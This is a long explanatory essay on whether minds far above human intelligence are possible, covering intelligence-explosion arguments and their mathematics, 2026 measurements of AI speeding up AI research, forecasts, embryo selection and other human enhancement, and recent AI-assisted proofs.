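4. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on.
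5. Machine intelligence would therefore rise far above human intelligence.

Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, which is too strong. He compared the machine with any one man, but large teams build advanced machines. A machine that outdid every individual designer might still be worse at design than the organisation that built it. Running many copies would probably close that gap. Step 4 has a bigger problem. Even if every machine can build a better one, the improvements might shrink so quickly that they add up to very little.

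### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers split the argument into three premises, one for each of his levels of machine intelligence.

1. *Equivalence*: there will be AI (at least at the average human level).
2. *Extension*: if there is AI, there will be AI+ (above every human).
3. *Amplification*: if there is AI+, there will be AI++ (vastly above every human).

Each premise assumes that nothing intervenes, such as a disaster or a decision to stop.

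The extension premise depends on what Chalmers calls an *extendible method*, a way of making intelligent systems that people can improve to make more intelligent ones. Biological reproduction produces human-level minds, but he points out that doing it better doesn't produce more intelligent babies. A wiki entry titled *extensibility argument for greater than human intelligence* suggests programming as an extendible method, since all known software seems improvable. Uploading may not qualify, because technicians might copy a brain accurately without learning how to make a better one.

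The amplification premise depends on the *proportionality thesis*. According to this thesis, as Chalmers stated it in his reply to critics, an increase of δ in intelligence among systems of a certain class yields an increase of δ in the intelligence of the systems they can design. Suppose humans are at level 100 and can design a machine at level 120. The machine is 20 points above its designers, so by the thesis it can design a machine 20 points above the best that humans could, at level 140. That machine can design one at level 160. Given enough rounds, the process passes any given level.

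Chalmers thought the most promising way to resist his argument was to deny this thesis. When a journal published 26 commentaries on his paper, he was mildly disappointed that none focused on the thesis.

### How quickly can the gains shrink?

If the first round gains 20 points and each later round gains half as much as the one before, the machines reach levels 120, 130, 135 and so on. The total gain never passes 40 points, however many rounds there are. The table shows the results for other ratios.

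| Each gain as a multiple of the last | Total gain after 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38.75 | 39.96 | 40 |
| 0.9 | 82 | 130 | 200 |
| 1 (the proportionality thesis) | 100 | 200 | None |
| 1.5 | 264 | 2,267 | None |

Diminishing returns alone therefore do not defeat the argument. If each gain is 0.9 times the one before, the total still approaches ten times the first gain. The total can even grow without limit while the gains shrink towards zero, as it does when the nth gain is 20 divided by n (20, 10, 6.7, 5 and so on). But that total takes more than 12,000 rounds to reach 200 points, so the lack of a limit would matter little in practice.

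Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, called the ratio k, after a number in nuclear physics. In a pile of uranium, k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. The reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies away if k is below 1. In the first self-sustaining pile, which Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. A small share of the neutrons came out after a delay, and without that delay the count would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same k.

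AI improvements have a similar delay. One that requires a new chip factory takes years to take effect, while a better algorithm might take effect within days. Two loops with the same k could therefore run at very different speeds.

A second model uses years instead of rounds. Let I be a mind's intelligence, with a starting value of 1, and suppose that it grows according to

dI/dt = 0.1 × I<sup>p</sup>

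The left side is the rate of growth per year. The exponent p specifies how strongly present intelligence affects that rate.

| | Year 2 | Year 5 | Year 9 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.5 | 1.21 | 1.56 | 2.10 | 2.25 |
| p = 1 | 1.22 | 1.65 | 2.46 | 2.72 |
| p = 2 | 1.25 | 2.00 | 10 | Infinite |

With p = 1, the growth is exponential, like compound interest. With any p above 1, it is *hyperbolic*, meaning the formula reaches infinity at a definite date. According to Genewein and colleagues, Ray Solomonoff first discussed this possibility for self-improving AI in 1985. No real system becomes infinite, so the formula would stop applying at some point before year ten.

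All three curves bend upwards, and after two years they are almost the same. An observer with slightly noisy measurements could not tell which curve the world was following until late. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that extreme explosions may be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

### The scale again

Both models treat intelligence as a number with meaningful distances, but no existing scale of general intelligence has them, and the choice of scale can completely change the result. For example, we can relabel every mind on the p = 2 curve using the formula J = 2 − 1/I, which keeps all minds in the same order and the starting mind at 1. J then rises by a steady 0.1 a year and reaches 2 in year ten. With correct arithmetic, one person could describe these events as an explosion to infinity and another as slow, even progress towards a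 modest ceiling.

Asking whether p is greater than 1 is therefore meaningless until we say what I measures. Some questions have the same answer on every scale, such as whether a mind outperforms 30,000 experts in year nine. Other quantities have natural units, such as how many AI researchers a given set of computers can run or how long those researchers take to finish a project. Arguments about returns are stronger when they use such quantities.

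### The case for high returns

Yudkowsky described three positions on how k might turn out. The pessimistic one starts from the fact that, for most interesting tasks in computer science, steady gains in performance take exponentially more computing power. An AI that put work w into improving itself would then gain only about log(w). If it put in 100 units, it would gain 4.61 (using natural logarithms). Reinvesting that gain would raise the figure to 4.65, and further reinvestment would hardly change it, a result Yudkowsky called a fizzle.

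In the middle position, k is slightly above 1, as it has been for the world economy, which has grown roughly exponentially for decades. Any single AI would contribute little compared with billions of people, and growth would speed up gradually as AI took over more of the work. Yudkowsky attributed a view of this kind to Hanson, who had predicted that the world economy would eventually take between a month and a year to double.

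Yudkowsky argued for a k well above 1. He reasoned that if better minds were exponentially harder to produce, evolution should have taken far longer over each successive advance. But it did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He also pointed out that humans have never been able to use agriculture, science or computing to give themselves bigger brains or faster neurons. An AI could use its gains to enlarge and speed up its own mind, so its growth should be steeper than anything in human history.

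The evolutionary argument is fragile. Yudkowsky calls his short version "incredibly oversimplified" and discusses two complications at length: what is hard for evolution may not be hard for engineers, and only a species that had managed to evolve intelligence would be here to study the question. The point about reinvestment is better, because it shows that past economic growth sets no upper limit on what an AI could do. But it doesn't show that the returns would be high, since nobody has yet built a system that fully reinvests its gains in improving itself, and so there is no record of success or failure. Yudkowsky proposed that everyone in the dispute write down an explicit curve of returns, so that historical evidence could rule some of them out.

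### Thorstad's case against

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad takes the hypothesis to be that the general intelligence of artificial agents will grow at an accelerating rate through recursive self-improvement, and that this growth will produce a discontinuity in human history. He doubts that the growth will accelerate.

One of his reasons is that good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

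Progress can still speed up if the supply of researchers grows faster than the difficulty. Suppose an improvement in software lets a laboratory run twice as many AI researchers on the same computers, and twice as many researchers do twice the work. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, they finish it in three quarters of the time. When the first doubling takes a year, the second takes nine months and the third less than seven, and in theory infinitely many doublings fit into four years. If each doubling instead takes three times as much work as the last, the second takes 18 months and the third 27, so progress slows but never stops.

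By this test, the chip figures are less discouraging than they look. Density doubled about 20 times over the period, so an 18-fold rise in effort means roughly 15% more researchers for each doubling. If each doubling of density had also doubled the number of researchers, progress would have accelerated sharply. Chips did not do research in those decades, though, and AI research may be getting harder at a different rate. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, describes an economic model by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas. They find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of it has cost more than the last, and they conclude that this makes an intelligence explosion less likely.

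Thorstad's second reason is bottlenecks, which limit the overall speed-up according to Amdahl's law. This is a good argument against improvement over a weekend but a much weaker one against improvement over 20 years, since a bottleneck limits how fast improvement happens and need not limit how far it eventually goes. Researchers also look for ways around bottlenecks, for example by testing ideas on small models before large ones.

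Thorstad also finds too little support for the claim that growth would be *sustained*. Chalmers had argued that even small differences in ability can have large effects on design, as when Alan Turing helped to invent the computer and an average person invented nothing important. But this example compares two people at one moment, when a great discovery was within reach. It doesn't show that the next increase in ability, or the fiftieth, would help as much. Thorstad seems to be right, since neither Good nor Chalmers gave strong evidence that returns stay high over many rounds of improvement, and no such evidence could have existed when they wrote.

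How much this matters depends on the outcome being predicted. A mind substantially above the human level may require only a few productive rounds of improvement, while a discontinuity in human history, or Chalmers's AI++, may require many.

### Other routes, and what might block them

Recursive improvement is one of four pathways to superintelligence that Genewein and colleagues discuss. The others are scaling up human-level AI with more computing power, a shift to a new kind of AI, and large groups of AI agents working together. Several could operate at once.

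Scaling has the clearest record. Over the past decade, computing power per dollar has risen about 1.5-fold a year, and spending on AI hardware about 2.5-fold. Better algorithms have cut the computing power needed for a given result about threefold a year. Together, these gains multiply *effective compute* by about 11 a year, which Genewein and colleagues round down to 10. Another decade at that rate would multiply it by ten billion. Even if spending stopped growing, they estimate that the cost of a fixed AI task would fall at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs a billion dollars today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years.

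More effective compute need not bring proportionally greater ability. If steady gains need exponentially growing effective compute, a tenfold yearly increase buys only steady gains. Genewein and colleagues treat this as open. They also discuss several frictions:

- Developers may run out of high-quality training data, though they might replace it with data that AI systems generate by acting in simulations and in the real world.
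- The present approach to AI may reach its natural limits by the end of the decade.
- More advanced systems may need so much more computing power that laboratories can run few of them.
- Investment can't grow 2.5-fold a year for ever.

Frictions usually turn runaway growth into an S-shaped curve, which climbs steeply and then levels off. For AI that improves AI, nobody knows where the curve would start to level off. It could be below human level or far above it.

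The frictions affect some pathways more than others. A shortage of data would hurt scaling more than it would hurt a new kind of AI that learned from less data. High running costs would hurt large collectives most. An obstacle that ended recursive improvement might therefore leave another pathway open.

The Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, favoured the argument from repeated self-improvement, but it also held that a single mind significantly beyond the human range would matter a great deal even if it never improved itself or built a successor. Such a mind could still find proofs, drugs and strategies that humans had missed. In Chalmers's terms, the extension premise would be enough for that, even if the proportionality thesis were false.

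### What laboratories have measured

In September 2026, Anthropic began publishing figures on how much AI contributes to AI research. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking the share of research and development that AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies allocate their computing power.

Anthropic estimated that its model, Claude, led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed. Separate copies of Claude then rated each one on a scale from the research group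 Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (the AI works entirely alone). At AL4, the AI does most of a task from high-level instructions while humans supervise. None of the work reached AL5, but AI was at least a collaborator on more than 90% of it.

Claude was therefore judging Claude, and both stages of the rating might share a bias. The rise since February is probably more reliable than the level, provided the raters applied the same standard throughout. The share of tasks an AI does is also a poor guide to how much it speeds up research. If an AI did 26% of the work instantly and nobody did the rest any faster, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. Most of any larger speed-up would have to come from the tasks on which people and AI work together.

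METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the speed directly. It spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data on models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. Most of the evidence concerns tasks with clear right answers. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of it.

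Readers can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence its authors found most informative. Still, METR was free to publish its overall conclusions. The writer Ramez Naam had claimed in September 2026 that there was no sign yet of AI progress speeding up, which is hard to reconcile with a twofold acceleration.

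A doubled pace implies a much larger increase in research labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much larger:

1. Progress comes from better algorithms as well as from more computing power. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace rises only with the square root of labour, so labour must increase four- to ninefold.
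3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, which pushes the requirement to perhaps tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally reported a roughly twelvefold gain. Cotra likens it to each researcher living ten days for every day that passes outside.

Others disagree about how much labour must increase to double progress. Anthropic had earlier estimated about 40-fold, roughly ten times the gain it was then observing. An analyst at the safety research group Redwood Research replied, in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, that a fivefold gain would be enough. The lower figure would make the loop much stronger, because each round of improvement would contribute more to the next.

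By June 2026, human code review had already become a bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The same article describes a test of research judgement at difficult points in real projects. Claude's choice of next step matched the human's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, so AI was also improving at a part of the work that people might have expected to be a bottleneck. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR observed no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

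This is evidence that the improvement loop has begun, with humans still in it. It is much weaker evidence about p. In the growth model above, the yearly gain rises even when p is 0.5, so a faster pace fits all three curves. "Twice the pace" is also measured in benchmark points, and the benchmark's scale might stretch or compress the underlying gains.

### When, and on what assumption

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, brought its dates forward. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think that a *superhuman AI researcher* will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. At roughly that point, a company would rather keep its automated researchers than have the world's best human team working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before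 2028. Less than three months earlier, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress in the group, had given only even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

Lifland and colleagues tried several methods. Extrapolating AI's *research taste*, its skill at choosing what to investigate, gave July or September 2027. Extrapolating Anthropic's automation ratings gave late 2027, and staff reports of their own productivity gave mid-2028. The dates agree fairly well, but most draw on information from the same company over roughly the same year, so they are not independent. METR's estimate influenced the group more than any other single source, and it had surprised them. Their most aggressive earlier model had assigned less than a 4% chance to an AI-driven acceleration that large by November 2026.

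Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, had seen the same public evidence when he debated Kokotajlo later that month. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gives 2040 as his median date for full automation. The 13-year gap overstates the disagreement because full automation is a different event from the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher. When both were asked whether an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, Erdil put the probability at around 20% and Kokotajlo put it above 50%.

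Erdil attributes the difference mainly to one premise, the *software-only singularity*, which is the proportionality thesis applied to software alone. On this premise, AI systems with a fixed stock of computers and a roughly fixed amount of outside data could keep making AI research more efficient, by many factors of ten, before the gains ran out. The result might be ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence supports a probability of perhaps 10–20% over the next three years, and Kokotajlo puts it above 50%.

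Patel, who hosted the debate, had argued earlier in November that AI research resembles mathematics. Smith quotes him as saying that in both, AI can practise thousands of times on problems with checkable answers and combine ideas from neighbouring fields. If so, AI may soon match the best human researchers, as it has in mathematics. But getting better at finding improvements would not resolve Erdil's doubt about how many large ones remain to be found without more computers.

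METR's figures can't settle that, because Anthropic's computing power kept growing while its research sped up. A laboratory could test the premise by adding no computing power for a year and seeing whether its AI researchers kept up the pace, but competition gives every company a strong reason not to try.

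## Could enhanced humans become substantially smarter than any human so far?

Many transhumanists hoped to become the smarter minds themselves, not just to build them. One of the first technical papers on surpassing human intelligence advised looking elsewhere. In *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (1956), the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby observed that testers found few people with IQs over 150 and none over 200. The Romans, he suggested, may have thought of breeding stronger slaves to do heavy work, but the real advance came when James Watt tapped the power of steam. A modern workman controls a thousand horsepower with muscles that supply about a tenth of one. An "intelligence-amplifier" of the same ratio, Ashby wrote, would give a thinker an IQ of a million. (IQ has no true zero, so the figure is only a flourish.)

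Ashby treated problem-solving as selecting the right answer from many possible ones. If I decide to phone Green instead of Brown, I make one bit of selection, because there are two names. A secretary who then finds Green's number among 50,000 others makes 15.6 bits. In the same way, a designer could specify what counts as a solution and leave a machine to find it. Ashby's own machine, the homeostat, tried settings at random from about 300,000 until it found one that kept its four needles steady.

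That works for 300,000 settings, but each additional bit doubles the number of candidates, so a random search soon becomes hopeless. The search also leaves the designer no smarter than before.

### People with better tools

Vinge thought that *intelligence amplification*, meaning closer partnership between people and computers, would probably be a much easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than AI. Human brains already contain solutions to the hardest design problems, so engineers would only have to add to what the brain already does. In 1993, he guessed that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could get top marks on any written intelligence test.

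Whether that makes the person more intelligent depends on how we classify the workstation. Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, distinguish an enhancement, which changes how someone's body or mind functions, from a useful tool. A calculator is a tool because it does the arithmetic for us without improving our own ability to do it.

A team of humans and computers can keep getting better while the humans' share of the work shrinks to almost nothing, as chess shows. Vinge proposed letting such teams enter tournaments, and in 2005 two amateurs with ordinary computers won an online event against teams that included grandmasters. But as the programs improved, the human partners had less and less to contribute. In *The Technological Singularity* (2010), Vinge himself wrote that in this context "biological life doesn't have legs". To become smarter in their own right, people would have to change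 their brains.

### Choosing among embryos

Companies already sell one method that aims to do this, at least for the next generation. *Embryo selection* works as follows:

1. A clinic fertilises several eggs. A typical cycle of in vitro fertilisation (IVF) yields about five viable embryos.
2. A laboratory takes a few cells from each embryo and reads its DNA at many points where people differ.
3. A computer gives each embryo a *polygenic score*. It counts the genetic variants associated with higher intelligence, weighting each by the strength of that association in a large study of other people.
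4. The clinic transfers the embryo with the highest score.

The expected gain over an average embryo from the same parents is roughly

G = m<sub>n</sub> × r × σ / √2

- m<sub>n</sub> is how far the best of n random draws from a bell curve lies above the mean, in standard deviations. It is 1.16 for five draws, 1.54 for ten and 3.24 for a thousand.
- r is the correlation between the score and the trait.
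- σ is the trait's standard deviation, which for IQ is 15 points.
- The √2 is there because the scores of siblings have only half the variance of scores in the whole population.

A hundred times as many embryos, a thousand instead of ten, would only about double the gain. A better score would help more.

Carl Shulman and Bostrom made the best-known projection in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014). They assumed that predicted IQ varies among a couple's embryos with a standard deviation of 7.5 points. That is what the formula gives for a perfect score if genes account for half of the differences in IQ. The blog post *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) reproduces their table:

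| Selection | Projected gain in IQ points |
|---|---|
| Best of 2 embryos | 4.2 |
| Best of 10 | 11.5 |
| Best of 100 | 18.8 |
| Best of 1,000 | 24.3 |
| Best of 10, repeated for 5 generations | Under 65 |
| Best of 10, repeated for 10 generations | Under 130 |

Real scores were far from perfect. In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019) used a score from a study of about 235,000 people that explained only 4.3% of the variation in IQ. They simulated embryos from the genomes of real adults and estimated that selecting the highest-scoring embryo would gain about 2.5 IQ points with five embryos and 3 with ten.

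Any one couple might get much more or less than that. Karavani and colleagues also examined 28 large families with grown children, using height because its score was much more accurate. The child with the highest score was the tallest in only seven families and was shorter than the siblings' average in five.

Later estimates are higher. In *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, the geneticist Sasha Gusev calculates that selecting from ten embryos with the best score obtainable from studies of this type would gain about 6 points. In November 2026 Nucleus Genomics was projecting a 14.3-point difference among ten embryos, according to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* (2026). If that is the gap between the lowest and highest embryos, the gain over the average is about half that, or 7 points, which is still above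 Gusev's maximum.

There is some doubt about the company's figure. A score can predict well in the population partly because it picks up differences between families, such as wealth. Siblings share those, so only a test within families can show how well the score separates embryos, as the blogger Scott Alexander explains in *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* (2025). IVF also loses embryos at every stage, and the top-scoring one may not survive. When the independent researcher Gwern Branwen accounted for these losses in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, the gain from using the best score of 2016 fell from about 3 points to between 0.4 and 0.7. Porneso (2026) reports in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* that professional organisations call the companies' promises premature and reckless, and that scientists are divided.

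If the 7 points are real and every child gets them, the share of people above 145 would roughly quadruple, from about 1 in 740 to 1 in 180. That might matter a great deal to science. But the top score among eight billion people would rise only from about 195 to about 202, so embryo selection would make exceptional people more common without producing anyone far beyond them. Average test scores have already risen by more than 7 points, gaining about three points a decade for much of the twentieth century, yet the leading physicists of 2000 were not far more capable than those of 1900. Some of that rise, though, may reflect familiarity with tests.

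### Ten generations in a laboratory

*Iterated embryo selection*, which Shulman first described in 2009, would repeat selection over several generations without waiting for each one to grow up. Technicians would take stem cells from the best embryos, turn them into eggs and sperm, cross these to make new embryos, and select again. Shulman and Bostrom supposed that each round might take six months or less, so ten rounds would fit into five years. The final embryos would grow into children in the usual way.

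According to the online encyclopedia entry *Iterated embryo selection*, the main obstacle is making eggs and sperm from stem cells. Researchers have done this in mice. In 2025 a team in Oregon made human eggs with DNA from skin cells, but the resulting embryos had abnormal chromosomes. Branwen guessed that the whole procedure would cost between $1 million and $100 million and might not be feasible for decades. It would also need many donors to avoid inbreeding, so the children would be only distantly related to any one donor.

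### Hsu's hundred standard deviations

Stephen Hsu, a physicist who co-founded an embryo-testing company, argued in a 2014 article that such a process could raise intelligence to at most about 100 standard deviations above the present average.

Suppose that 10,000 genetic variants affect intelligence, that each has the same small effect, and that everyone has an even chance of getting the favourable version of each one. The average person would then have 5,000 favourable versions, with a standard deviation of 50. The luckiest of the hundred billion people who have ever lived would have about 5,335. Someone with all 10,000 would be 100 standard deviations above the average. If genes account for half of the variation in IQ, that corresponds to more than 1,000 IQ points. No IQ test could make such a score meaningful, but the argument doesn't depend on IQ. The people who have lived so far have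 had only a tiny fraction of the possible human genomes, and the best combinations are almost certainly not among them.

Selective breeding can take a population well outside its original range. At eight weeks, a commercial broiler chicken of 2005 weighed more than four times as much as a 1957 breed raised on the same feed.

Hsu's calculation works only if the effects of the variants add up. In *SRG 4*, an online reading group discussion of Bostrom's book, one participant objects that the effect of a variant depends on which others are present. Another replies that simple addition already accounts for most of the inherited variation. The reply is right about people alive now, who all have roughly half of the favourable variants. But the effects may not keep adding up in someone with 7,000 or 10,000 of them, just as a curve can look straight over a short stretch and still bend further along.

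The same calculation gives an implausible result for height, which also depends on thousands of variants. With the figures that Karavani and colleagues use for men (an average of 176 cm, a standard deviation of 6 cm and a heritability of 80%), it predicts a man more than seven metres tall. He would be four times normal height and, with the same proportions, 64 times normal weight, but his bones would have only 16 times the normal cross-sectional area. Adding more "tall" variants would stop producing taller healthy men long before that height. Brains must have limits too, though nobody knows how far away they are.

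Selecting for one trait also changes others. Karavani and colleagues point out that variants associated with higher IQ are also associated with autism and anorexia, and that breeding for growth and yield has caused serious health problems in chickens and dairy cattle. Breeders can see the damage in each generation and correct for it, but in iterated embryo selection nobody grows up between rounds, so technicians would have no adults to check their genetic score against. By the tenth round, they would be relying on a score derived from people quite unlike the embryos they were selecting.

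These objections invalidate the figure of 100 standard deviations but not Hsu's more modest conclusion. A person a few standard deviations beyond the historical maximum would need perhaps 5,600 favourable variants out of 10,000, a much smaller extrapolation. If iterated selection ever works, it could plausibly produce someone smarter than any human so far.

### Implants and drugs

Embryo selection can't make existing adults smarter, so they would need another method. *Brain-computer interfaces*, which connect a brain directly to a computer, have had their most impressive results in restoring abilities that patients have lost. In 2024 researchers at the University of California, Davis, reported that an implant let a man with motor neurone disease communicate by attempting to speak. It decoded his words with about 97% accuracy at around 32 words a minute, far slower than ordinary conversation,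 which runs at about 150.

Memory implants come closer to enhancement. In 2018 a team led by Robert Hampson stimulated the hippocampus, a region needed for forming memories, with patterns derived from each patient's own brain activity, and recall improved by about a third. But the patients had electrodes because of severe epilepsy, which often damages memory, so we can't tell from this result what stimulation would do for a healthy brain. There is no good evidence that any implant has made a healthy person generally smarter. Headsets that read brain activity from outside the skull are safer, but Erler and Müller report doubts about whether these devices measure attention reliably, let alone improve it.

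*SRG 4* summarises why Bostrom expected implants to fall short of superintelligence. Surgery is risky, our eyes and ears already take in information very well, and the brain probably has bottlenecks elsewhere. Sending thoughts directly from one brain to another would be harder still, since every brain stores its concepts differently.

Stimulant drugs can help healthy people try harder at dull work, but their effects on cognition are small, and they aren't a step towards a substantially smarter mind. A 2020 meta-analysis by Carl Roberts and colleagues found an average improvement on cognitive tests of about 0.2 standard deviations for methylphenidate (Ritalin), 0.1 for modafinil, and none for dextroamphetamine. Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues (2023) tested all three drugs on 40 healthy adults, who had to choose the most valuable set of items that would fit in a knapsack. On the drugs, participants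 worked longer and tried more combinations, but their choices became less systematic and their results were no better.

### Copying a brain

An upload would avoid the limits of surgery and chemistry. Making one would require mapping a brain, modelling its cells and running the result, and mapping has progressed furthest. In 1986, biologists published the wiring of a roundworm, which has 302 neurons. In 2024, the FlyWire consortium published the wiring of an adult fruit fly, which has about 139,000, and a year later the MICrONS consortium mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse brain containing some 500 million connections. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and a volume of over a million cubic millimetres. Recording one cubic millimetre of human cortex took 1.4 petabytes, so recording a whole brain at that resolution would take about 1.7 million petabytes.

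Emulating a brain also takes more than a map of its wiring. A computer model based on the fly map can predict which neurons respond when the fly tastes sugar, but it does not learn or age as a fly does. Researchers have had the worm's complete wiring diagram for four decades and still can't reproduce everything the worm does, largely because the diagram doesn't show how strong each connection is or how it changes with experience. Human emulation therefore looks distant unless AI greatly speeds up neuroscience, and even a perfect copy would at first be no smarter than the original.

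### Twenty-five years a round

Another participant in *SRG 4* rewrote Good's argument for an intelligence explosion with "person" in place of "machine". This version is as logical as the original and open to the same doubts about diminishing returns, but the timing is very different.

A child conceived at the end of 2026 will turn 25 in 2052, so the first enhanced generation could not start contributing to the research behind the next until then. Iterated selection could produce more genetic change in each round, but the children would still have to grow up before they could do research. AI developers, by contrast, release improved models within months. If they completed only one round of improvement a year, they would finish 25 rounds while the first enhanced children were becoming scientists. Even Erdil's median date for full automation, 2040, is 12 years before those children turn 25.

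In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, Pearce accepts that change through successive generations would take hundreds or perhaps thousands of years. He expects people to move faster by editing the genes in their own adult bodies. "Biohackers" would use narrow AI to simulate an edit, make it, and use their improved minds to plan the next. He thinks they could also grow new brain tissue and reshape the skull to hold it. On this view, humans would drive the intelligence explosion, using AI as a tool. Pearce also believes that digital computers are not conscious and that consciousness plays an essential role in thinking, so he doubts that software alone could match enhanced human minds across the full range of intelligence.

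Pearce's own example shows how difficult the editing would be. In 1999 Joe Tsien and colleagues gave mice extra copies of a gene for a receptor involved in memory. The mice learned better, but they later turned out to be more sensitive to pain. Pearce suggests that a person who copied the edit could add a second one to dull the pain, but he concedes that such complications would soon multiply. Trials would take decades, and because nearly everyone's genome is unique, an edit that helped one person might harm another. Many of the variants that affect intelligence probably also act while the brain is forming, in which case it would be too late to change them in an adult.

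Software that could predict the combined effect of thousands of edits on a living brain would remove much of this difficulty. But an AI capable of that could probably do AI research too, where it could test a change in days and undo any that failed.

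## Do any AI systems already meet the definitions?

Nobody has enhanced a human mind far beyond the ordinary range, so the only current candidates for transhuman intelligence are AI systems. The strongest publicly available systems in early December 2026 include Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Both companies also have models they have not released.

A full definition specifies whom a mind has to beat, at which tasks and by how much. Mathematics offers the best evidence of how far a mind beats people, because we know how long people failed to solve its famous problems and a computer can check a proof.

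### Points one unit apart

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart in a line give n − 1 pairs, and a unit square grid gives about 2n. Erdős found that a suitably rescaled grid gives slightly more, about n<sup>1 + C/log log n</sup> for some constant C. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, and he conjectured that the same is true of every arrangement.

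OpenAI (2026) announced in May that an internal model had disproved this. For infinitely many values of n, the model's arrangements have at least n<sup>1 + δ</sup> pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

The points of Erdős's grid correspond to numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Adding a number of size 1 to any point gives another point one unit away, so a number system with many such numbers produces many unit distances. The model used more elaborate number systems than Erdős had, and moved to a larger one whenever it needed more points. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) describes this move to larger systems as a novel ingredient. Number theorists already had most of the other tools, but perhaps most experts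 believed the conjecture and so had little reason to look for a counterexample.

The model produced the proof in one go, and people later used OpenAI's coding assistant to improve the write-up. OpenAI had not trained the model specifically for mathematics. The company had tried it on a collection of Erdős's problems, so this success is better evidence of what the model can do than of how often it succeeds.

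Alon and eight other mathematicians checked the proof and published a simpler version, remarking that part of the AI's argument was unnecessarily subtle. Others translated the proof into *Lean*, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The version in *Beyond the Library* (2026) is 14,831 lines long and assumes only two earlier theorems without proof.

### Two problems in optimisation

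On 24 November OpenAI released AI solutions to two open problems in *linear programming*, which means finding the best plan within a set of limits, such as the cheapest diet that contains enough of every nutrient. The researcher Sophie Huiberts (2026) calls them the two big open problems in optimisation in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*. The permitted plans form a many-sided solid, usually in a high-dimensional space, and if a best plan exists, there is normally one at a corner.

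Earlier algorithms that were guaranteed to be efficient could need more arithmetic steps when the numbers in the problem had more digits. The AI found an efficient algorithm whose number of steps does not depend on how many digits the numbers have. It also disproved the *polynomial Hirsch conjecture*, which held that a fairly short path along the edges joins any two corners of such a solid. The disproof, which Lean accepted, means that a method that only moves along the edges of the original solid cannot be quick from every starting corner, however it chooses its route.

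### The Riemann hypothesis

In August 2026 Claude tried to settle the Riemann hypothesis and failed, though Anthropic reports that the attempt produced a smaller result about the Riemann zeta function. The hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that the function's nontrivial zeros all lie on one line. If it is true, the number of primes below any given number stays about as close as possible to a smooth formula.

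On 20 November Levent Alpöge, who had announced the Jacobian counterexample in July, released a proof he had found with Claude. It also covers a more general form of the hypothesis. He released it as about 17 million lines of Lean, without a paper. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more Lean than humans have ever written.

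*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of how he and Claude divided the work. Alpöge had been planning to combine two ideas from a simpler setting, and he guided Claude to the right counterpart of that setting. From there, he writes, Claude "far outpaced me". For example, to study the primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain of about √X linked constructions called theta lifts, or about a thousand for the primes up to a million.

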